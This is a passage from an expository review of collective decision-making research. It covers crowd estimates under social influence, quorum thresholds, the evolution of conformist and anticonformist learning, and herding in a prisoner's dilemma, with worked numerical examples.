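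Multiplying the average weight of 0.3 by the average exponents gives 0.5 for the easy task, 0.9 for the medium one and 0.8 for the hard one. All three are below 1, which may be why no group followed a machine regardless of its payoffs. By comparison, the copying curve that Mori and colleagues measured for students who didn't know the answer to a quiz question has a slope of about 1.4 near an even split. Those students had no winnings of their own to learn from, so a small lead for one answer could grow.

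The experiment has two limitations. Group sizes depended partly on how many people were online when a session began, so the researchers did not assign them fully at random. Some of the larger groups on the easy task adapted faster than the fitted model predicted, which suggests that people also used cleverer strategies than the model allows, such as noticing which machine was quickly gaining users.

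### Estimates that converge

The jury theorem is about votes, but crowds can also be good at estimating numbers, such as the weight of an animal or next year's inflation. The group's answer is an average of its members' estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how this average changes when people see one another's estimates.

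In one experiment, 144 students in Zurich worked in groups of 12 and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for two others, and nothing for the remaining two. They earned money only for being close to the truth.

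Estimates converged when students could see others' answers, but the group's average hardly became more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

How much was lost depends on what one wants from the crowd. An identity links the three quantities that matter:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates

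Suppose the truth is 180 and two people estimate 100 and 300. Their average is 200, which has a squared error of 400. Their individual squared errors average 10,400, and the variance of their estimates is 10,000. If both people move halfway toward the average, to 150 and 250, each becomes more accurate, and their individual squared errors average only 2,900. The average is still 200, so the group's squared error is still 400.

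The same thing must have happened in Zurich. The variance fell sharply and the group's error fell slightly, so the average student moved closer to the truth. The harm was to anyone who judged the group's reliability by how much its members agreed. After students saw others' estimates, the truth lay further toward the edge of the group's range, and sometimes outside it. Students also became more confident, although the group's answer had barely improved. A government that consulted such a group could easily mistake a narrow range of confident estimates for accuracy.

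*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general. In its model, the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the initial estimates are.

A decade later, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, developed this idea and tested it on four earlier experiments. These had a total of 2,885 participants in 99 groups. The researchers asked when it helps for one person to have more influence than the rest. In their model, the group's answer is

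ω × (one random member's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average of all estimates)

where ω measures centralization. It is 0 if everyone has an equal say and 1 if a single person decides.

If estimates are spread evenly around the truth, the plain average is hard to improve on. But many real estimates are skewed, because most people guess low and a few guess far too high. Suppose the truth is 120, nine people guess 100, and one guesses 2,000. The average is 290, which is off by 170. If a randomly chosen member gets an extra weight of one third, the answer is off by 107 when that member is one of the nine. Centralization therefore brings the group closer to the truth nine times out of ten.

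The results of the four experiments match this prediction. Groups with more centralized influence had smaller errors when a skewed curve described the initial estimates better than a bell curve, as it did for most tasks. When the bell curve fit better, less centralized groups had smaller errors.

This doesn't show that groups should appoint a leader. In the example, the tenth member would pull the answer 740 away from the truth, so the average error is still exactly 170. In their model, Almaatouq and colleagues count how often a centralized group comes closer, and they note that other measures of success could favor other structures. For the experiments, they assume that any discussion makes influence more unequal, and do not measure directly who influenced whom. Some groups may have improved for another reason. In Zurich, for example, most students guessed too low, and a few huge guesses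 inflated the average they were shown, which pulled them up toward the truth.

A better way of averaging can solve much of the problem without any social influence. In the example, the geometric mean of the ten guesses, which is an average on a logarithmic scale, is 135. In Zurich, the first estimates of the number of murders had an ordinary average of 838 and a geometric mean of 174, and the true number was 198. Part of the disagreement about social influence is about how to average a crowd's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues judged their groups by the geometric mean, which left social influence less to improve, whereas Almaatouq and colleagues used the ordinary average.

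Social influence can also affect a group's vote differently from its average, as *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) shows. Suppose five students estimate how many messages an app loses per day and then vote on whether the number is above 100. Their estimates are 80, 90, 95, 120 and 315, which average 140, and the vote is three to two for "no". If everyone moves halfway toward the average, the average stays at 140, but all five estimates are now above 100 and the vote is unanimously "yes". If the true number is 98, social influence has turned a correct majority into a wrong one.

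### When the best cut-off is not one half

The jury theorem assumes that a voter is equally likely to be right whichever option is correct. Many decisions have two kinds of error that differ in how often they occur or how much harm they do. An animal may flee when there is no predator (a false alarm) or stay when there is one (a miss). In *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) show that majority rule often works badly in such cases. A group can do better with a quorum, the share of members who must favor an action before the group takes it.

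If there is danger, a certain share of a very large group will raise the alarm, and if there is none, a smaller share will. A quorum between these two shares distinguishes the cases almost perfectly. Writing a₊ for the probability that one individual is right when there is danger, and a₋ for the probability that she is right when there is none, the quorum q must satisfy

1 − a₋ < q < a₊

If individuals are correct with the same probability p in both cases, the quorum must lie between 1 − p and p. In the model of González-Avella and colleagues, T must lie in the same range for a population on a complete graph to learn the better option. This range always includes one half, but if the two accuracies differ, the range for the quorum may not.

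The accuracies depend on the stakes, because an individual who wants to avoid harmful mistakes adjusts how readily she raises the alarm. The table shows three cases that Marshall and colleagues simulated, and the percentages depend on the settings they used. Each individual hears a noise that tends to be louder when there is danger. She sounds the alarm if the noise exceeds a threshold, which she sets to minimize her own expected losses.

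| | Danger common, false alarms costly | Danger fairly common, equal costs | Danger fairly common, false alarms very costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of danger** | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| **Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss** | 4 times | the same | 10 times |
| **Individuals who raise the alarm if there is danger** | 91% | 91% | 17% |
| **Individuals who raise it if there is none** | 62% | 64% | 3% |
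| **How often one individual is right** | 85% | 75% | 41% |
| **How often the majority of a very large group is right** | 90% | 70% | 30% |

In the first two cases, most individuals raise the alarm whether or not there is danger, so a majority always does. In the second case, this makes a large group less accurate than one of its members. A quorum of 75 percent would solve the problem, because 91 percent of individuals raise the alarm when there is danger and 64 percent do when there is none.

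In the third case, false alarms are so harmful that most individuals stay quiet even when there is danger, and a majority never reacts. The quorum must then be between about 3 and 17 percent. With a suitable quorum, a group whose members are right less than half the time can almost always be right.

Harmful false alarms call for a low quorum because they make individuals very cautious about raising an alarm, so even a few alarms are strong evidence. If individuals' behavior did not depend on the harm, harmful false alarms would be a reason for a higher quorum.

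How often majority rule fails depends on how good the evidence is. In this model, majority rule works when the odds against danger, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a missed danger, fall within a certain range. With evidence as weak as in the table, that range is about 0.6 to 1.6, so majority rule fails in the third case, where the product is 3/7 × 10, or about 4.3. If danger raised the loudness of the noise by twice as much, the range would be about 0.14 to 7.4 and majority rule would work in all three cases.

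The inequality describes very large groups. In smaller ones, the best quorum also depends on group size, as *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* notes in discussing earlier work by Nitzan and Paroush. The judgments must also be independent, which is a strong assumption for animals that watch one another move. Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012), in *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, found that sticklebacks followed others to and from a feeding place once enough fish had set off. Some of the fish that set off may have been following others, so the number that set off may be larger than the number that had found food.

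A quorum works like the one-option threshold of Nowak and colleagues. With a quorum of 10 percent for fleeing, an animal that is staying put flees when more than 10 percent of the others are fleeing, but a fleeing animal stops only when more than 90 percent of the others are staying put. Agents with the same T for both options can't behave this way, even when one mistake is far more harmful than the other.

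## Does evolution favor trusting the majority?

The right quorum can make a group of poor judges almost infallible, but its members may not use it. A habit of following others spreads if it benefits the individuals who have it, even if it doesn't benefit the group. It can spread through natural selection or because people imitate those who do well.

### Copiers need people who don't copy

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) makes this point with an imaginary species, the "snerdwump". Some snerdwumps give up some fitness to find out which of two behaviors suits their environment, while others avoid that loss by copying a random member of the previous generation.

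The argument also works for the messaging apps. Suppose new students arrive each year and get a payoff of 2 from the better app and 0 from the worse one. A student can either test both apps or copy a random student from the year before. Testing always reveals the better app but lowers her payoff by 0.5, leaving her with 1.5. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that software updates change the apps, after which each is equally likely to be the better one.

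If almost everyone tests, a copier is right 90 percent of the time and earns 1.8. If nobody tests, copied choices eventually become so outdated that they are no better than a guess, which earns 1. When a share s of students copy, a copier earns

1 + 0.8(1 − s) / (1 − 0.8s)

The second part is the chance that the choice she copies goes back to a test that no update has since made worthless.

| Students who copy | A copier earns | A tester earns | Average student earns |
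|---|---|---|---|
| **almost none** | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| **25%** | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| **50%** | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| **75%** | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| **90%** | 1.29 | 1.50 | 1.31 |

Copying earns more than testing until 75 percent of students copy, and less after that, so the share who copy settles at 75 percent. The average student then earns 1.5, the same as if nobody could copy, because copiers gain by not testing the apps themselves but lose just as much by relying on old information. Only 81 percent of students use the better app, whereas all of them would if everyone tested.

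The average would be highest if slightly under half of the students copied. But at that point another student would still gain by copying, and her copying would harm those who later copy her.

Rogers thought human culture plainly helps people survive, so it must have features that his model leaves out. For example, people may copy those who are successful, improve on what they copy, or copy only when their own information is poor. *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning strategies* (2023) notes that some later changes to the model did not remove the paradox. The paradox is hard to escape as long as some people always test, because testers' payoff doesn't depend on how many others copy, and copiers must get the same payoff as testers if both types survive.

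### When conformity evolves

Rogers's copiers each pick one person at random to copy, so they adopt options in proportion to their popularity. In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analyzed copiers who favor the more popular option. In the simplest version of their model, each newcomer observes three random people. If all three agree, she copies them. If they split two to one, she sides with the majority with probability (2 + D)/3.

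When D is 0, this probability is two-thirds, the same as if she copied one of the three at random. When D is 1, she always sides with the majority. When D is negative, she sides with it less often than its popularity warrants, which is anticonformity. If a share x of the population uses app A, the share among newcomers is

x' = x + Dx(1 − x)(2x − 1)

Suppose 60 percent of people use A. If people are conformists with a D of 1, the share after one step is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 64.8 percent, and after five steps it is 97 percent. If they are anticonformists with a D of −1, the share falls to 55.2 percent after one step and 51 percent after three, then keeps getting closer to an even split.

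Near an even split, a D of 1 has about the same effect as a conformity exponent of 1.5, which is lower than most of the averages in the slot-machine experiment. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows that even an exponent of 1.1 eventually brings everyone to the option that was most common at the start, if nothing else affects their choices.

Whether conformity benefits the individual depends on how often the majority is right. If 80 percent of people use the better app, a random copier is right 80 percent of the time and a conformist with a D of 1 is right 89.6 percent of the time. If an update then makes the other app better, the random copier is right 20 percent of the time and the conformist only 10.4 percent. The gain and the loss are both 9.6 percentage points, so conformity helps if majorities this large are right more often than wrong.

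Tooby had objected that conformity would do badly in a changing environment, because it would preserve old habits after each change. In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) tested this objection by simulating several groups that exchanged migrants and whose local environments occasionally changed. Genes determined how often people copied others instead of relying on their own evidence, and how conformist they were when they copied. At the start, nearly everyone relied only on their own evidence. Each simulation ran for 300,000 generations.

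Strong conformity evolved under most conditions. In the main setting, people's own evidence was right 84 percent of the time, and 2 percent of each group migrated per generation. When the environment had a 2 percent chance of changing each generation, people copied 67 percent of the time and D was close to 1. When the chance was 30 percent, they copied only 20 percent of the time, but D was still above 0.8. D fell steeply only when the chance exceeded about 40 percent.

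People in unstable environments therefore copied others less often, but still favored the majority when they did copy. This is probably because most of them relied on their own evidence, so the majority was soon right again after the environment changed.

Conformity was weaker when people's own evidence was almost useless or almost perfect, and when nobody migrated. Without migrants bringing in habits that suit other places, most people already behave correctly, so copying a random person works nearly as well as copying the majority.

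*Meta-control of social learning strategies* (2021) reports a similar pattern. After a single change in the best option, individual learners increased relative to conformists until most of the population had learned the new best option, and then conformists dominated again. Learners who copied successful individuals adapted faster than conformists but lost their advantage in highly uncertain environments.

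Henrich and Boyd did not let D fall below zero, so their simulations can't show whether anticonformity would survive. Boyd and Richerson's equation implies that anticonformity can help a learner when her best option is rare among the people she observes. If only 20 percent of them use the app that suits her, she picks it 29.6 percent of the time with a D of −1 and 10.4 percent of the time with a D of 1.

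This can happen when people have different needs. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2016) points out that conformity harms a learner whose best option differs from that of the people around her. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* simulated a majority and a minority group and found that conformity worked well for the majority. For the minority, it was no better or worse than random copying unless both groups had the same needs.

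### Conformists and skeptics in competition

The people in these models copy what others do. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2025), agents instead use other people's beliefs to interpret their own evidence. In each period, the world is in one of two states, and state A has probability q. Each agent receives a private signal about the current state and updates her belief with Bayes' rule. There are five types of agents, which differ in how reliable they think the signal is.

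- Naive agents know how reliable it really is.
- Self-reliant agents ("auto-referential" in the paper) treat a signal as strong if it supports what they already believe and as weak if it doesn't.
- Skeptical agents do the reverse.
- Conformists choose the interpretation that brings them closer to the population's average belief.
- Anticonformists choose the one that takes them further from it.

Suppose an agent is 80 percent sure of A. Signals are right 70 percent of the time, but every type except the naive one treats them as either 60 or 80 percent reliable. The table shows how sure she is of A after one more signal.

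| | After a signal for B | After a signal for A |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 63% | 90% |
| **Self-reliant** | 73% | 94% |
| **Skeptical** | 50% | 86% |
| **Conformist, if the average belief is 55%** | 50% | 86% |
| **Conformist, if the average belief is 95%** | 73% | 94% |

A conformist who is much more confident than the crowd acts like a skeptical agent, and one who is much less confident acts like a self-reliant agent.

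A "skeptical" agent in this model pays no attention to others and readily abandons her own current belief, unlike an agent with a high T, who keeps her choice when others disagree. This use of "skeptical" is closer to Cabrales and Uriarte's. In a 2026 revision, Innocenti and Rozzi call the skeptical type "under-confident".

At regular intervals, selection replaces some of the agents whose beliefs are far from q with newcomers of random types. Conformists became the largest group in almost every setting, and anticonformists did worst.

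How well the other types did depended on how predictable the state was. Agents treat all their signals as evidence about a single fixed state, so a naive agent eventually becomes certain of A if A is the more common state. If A occurs 60 percent of the time, her certainty is off by 40 percentage points, while a belief of 50 percent would be off by 10. If A occurs 95 percent of the time, certainty is off by 5 points and a belief of 50 percent by 45. Skeptical agents, who tend to have mild beliefs, therefore do better than naive and self-reliant agents when the state is hard to predict, and worse when it is easy.

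Conformists do well because following the average makes their beliefs depend less on individual luck. They also inherit any error in the average, but selection limits this error by removing inaccurate agents. Because conformists keep using their own signals, they don't start an information cascade.

This is weaker support for trusting the majority than it may seem, because all five types confuse the current state with its probability. An agent who counted signals would eventually do better than any of them. For example, if A occurs 60 percent of the time and signals are right 70 percent of the time, 54 percent of signals favor A, and she could calculate q from that figure. The conformists' success therefore depends partly on their rivals making the same mistake. The survival of all five types is not strong evidence for diversity either, because newcomers get random types, so no type can disappear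 for good.

### A taste for unusual opinions

The crowd in that model stays useful partly because newcomers keep arriving with moderate beliefs. In *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, De Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues (2021) look for a way that people's own preferences could keep a crowd diverse.

The analysis starts from a model by Curty and Marsili with two kinds of forecasters. Informed agents form their own opinions and are right with probability p, while followers ask a few people and adopt the majority opinion. A follower who asks 11 informed agents, each right 52 percent of the time, is right about 55 percent of the time. Following therefore spreads even if gathering information carries no penalty, unlike in Rogers's model, where copiers spread because they avoid such a penalty. But as followers become more common, they increasingly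 ask one another and may all settle on a wrong answer. Following stops spreading once it is no more accurate than being informed.

Choosing advisers by past accuracy made things worse. Followers in the simulations sometimes replaced the adviser with the worst recent record, who was often an informed agent. Most followers make the same forecast, so their records are similar, while informed agents' records vary more and are more often the worst. Followers ended up right only about half the time.

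De Courson and colleagues then gave some followers a taste for originality, meaning that they give an adviser extra credit when her forecast differs from the average of all their advisers. For example, if ten advisers predict A and one predicts B, the one who predicts B gets extra credit.

| Adviser's score | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Each of the ten who predicted A, without extra credit** | 1 | 0 |
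| **Each of the ten who predicted A, with extra credit** | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| **The one who predicted B, without extra credit** | 0 | 1 |
| **The one who predicted B, with extra credit** | 0.91 | 1.91 |

With the extra credit, an adviser gains a lot when she alone is right and loses little when she alone is wrong. This helps informed agents keep their audience.

Such a taste can help the group without surviving selection. In the model, an agent's chance of leaving offspring depends on

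forecasting record − cost of information + ω × number of listeners

where ω is the value of being listened to. If ω is low, informed agents have no reason to accept their lower accuracy, so they die out and nobody has any information left. If it is high, followers with a taste for originality die out because they attract fewer listeners than ordinary followers do. Informed agents then lose their audience and die out too.

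At intermediate values, all three types can coexist. When they do, about one person in ten holds the minority opinion. Informed agents are right less often than followers on average, but rewards from their listeners make up for it. In a cascade, by contrast, people who keep following their own signals help their successors but do worse themselves. Some populations at intermediate values still ended up with followers who were right only half of the time, and even in successful populations, followers sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

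The reward for originality also benefits anticonformists, who can seem independent by adopting the minority opinion without knowing anything. When informed agents were right only 52 percent of the time, anticonformists spread at intermediate values of ω. Followers were then no longer more accurate than informed agents, and the population split about evenly. When informed agents were more accurate, anticonformists failed because their forecasts were too often wrong. Anticonformity therefore persists in this model when the truth is hard to predict, because listeners then struggle to tell experts from impostors.

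### Herding in a prisoner's dilemma

In the models so far, following others is a way to find the right answer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player already knows which choice gives the higher payoff, but everyone is worse off if all players make that choice. With the standard payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

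Schweitzer, Mavrodiev and Tessone (2013), in *How Can Social Herding Enhance Cooperation?*, study agents who each play this game with four others. An agent gives a weight of ζ to how popular each strategy is among those four, and a weight of 1 − ζ to payoffs, which always tell her to defect. In a well-mixed population where a share f cooperate, cooperation changes at the rate

df/dt = ζh(f) − f

where h(f) is the chance that an agent would cooperate if she went by popularity alone.

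If agents copy in proportion to popularity, h(f) equals f and cooperation dies out for every ζ below 1. Setting ζ to 0.95 only makes it die out 20 times more slowly than if agents cared solely about payoffs. For cooperation to last, herding must add cooperators fast enough to replace those who defect for the payoff.

Schweitzer and colleagues achieved this by changing what agents do in a tie, when two of their four partners cooperate and two defect. If agents cooperate in more than half of ties, and copy in proportion to popularity when there is no tie, cooperation can last once ζ is above about 0.7. For example, if they cooperate in 80 percent of ties and ζ is 0.85, cooperation dies out if it starts below about 15 percent and otherwise settles at about 60 percent.

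Herding in this example has a built-in bias toward cooperation. The paper lists the same switching probabilities for both strategies, so cooperators in a tie are as likely to switch as defectors. But its equation and conclusion require ties to favor cooperation. If agents treated both strategies alike in ties, and otherwise copied in proportion to popularity, cooperators could never stay in the majority. Schweitzer and colleagues see the tie rule as an easy way to steer a population, since it affects only people who are undecided; someone would still have to choose the direction.

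Herding without such a preference can protect cooperation that is already common. Suppose agents follow the majority of their four partners, toss a coin in a tie, and have a ζ of 0.95. According to the equation, cooperation then settles at about 94 percent if it starts above 56 percent, and dies out if it starts lower. In simulations by Schweitzer and colleagues, however, this kind of copying led to defection, possibly because of the starting conditions or who interacted with whom.

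*Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* also finds that conformism can make cooperation stable alongside defection. But in its simulations of competition between groups, conformism tended to hinder the spread of cooperation, probably because conformism also suppresses cooperation in groups where it is still rare.

The model fixes ζ, so it doesn't show whether selection would favor herding, but the payoffs suggest that it would not. If 60 percent of a well-mixed population cooperate, someone who always defects earns 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 per game, while the average player earns 2.44. Agents who care only about payoffs would spread until too few herders were left to sustain cooperation, and everyone would then earn 1 per game. The exploitation runs the opposite way in Rogers's model, where copiers take advantage of people who learn for themselves.

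### Would selection favor a particular T?

T itself does not evolve in any of these models. D changes how strongly people respond to a majority, but the point where they start to favor an option stays at one half. Most of the copiers are also newcomers who have not yet made a choice, whereas T is about leaving a choice one already holds.

*Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* comes somewhat closer, because it lets people respond differently to a slight majority than to an 80 percent majority. But it examines how the popularity of options such as baby names changes, without competition between different ways of responding to a majority.

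Henrich and Boyd let a threshold evolve, but it applies to private evidence. Each person acts on her own evidence if it is strong enough and otherwise copies. The copying rates they report imply that this threshold was much higher in more stable environments. When the environment had a 2 percent chance of changing per generation, people acted on their own evidence only if it favored one option by odds of about 18 to 1. When the chance was 30 percent, odds of a little over 2 to 1 were enough.

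The threshold learning model of González-Avella and colleagues gives some idea of how selection might act on T. Suppose reviews are right 60 percent of the time, and everyone on a complete graph has a T of 0.2, so people keep switching and 60 percent use the better app at any time. A newcomer with a T of 0.5 follows reviews that favor the better app and ignores those that favor the other one. She soon uses the better app permanently and does better than the rest. The same is true if she joins a frozen population with a T of 0.8. If using the better app helps people survive or attracts imitators, a T of 0.5 should spread in both populations.

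But, as in the earlier example with unequal thresholds, everyone moves to the better app once slightly more than half of the population has a T of 0.5. Both thresholds then do equally well, so selection between them stops and almost half of the population keeps a T of 0.2 or 0.8. If the better app sometimes changed, a low T could even have an advantage for a while, because people with a low T would be the first to respond when a few others switched.
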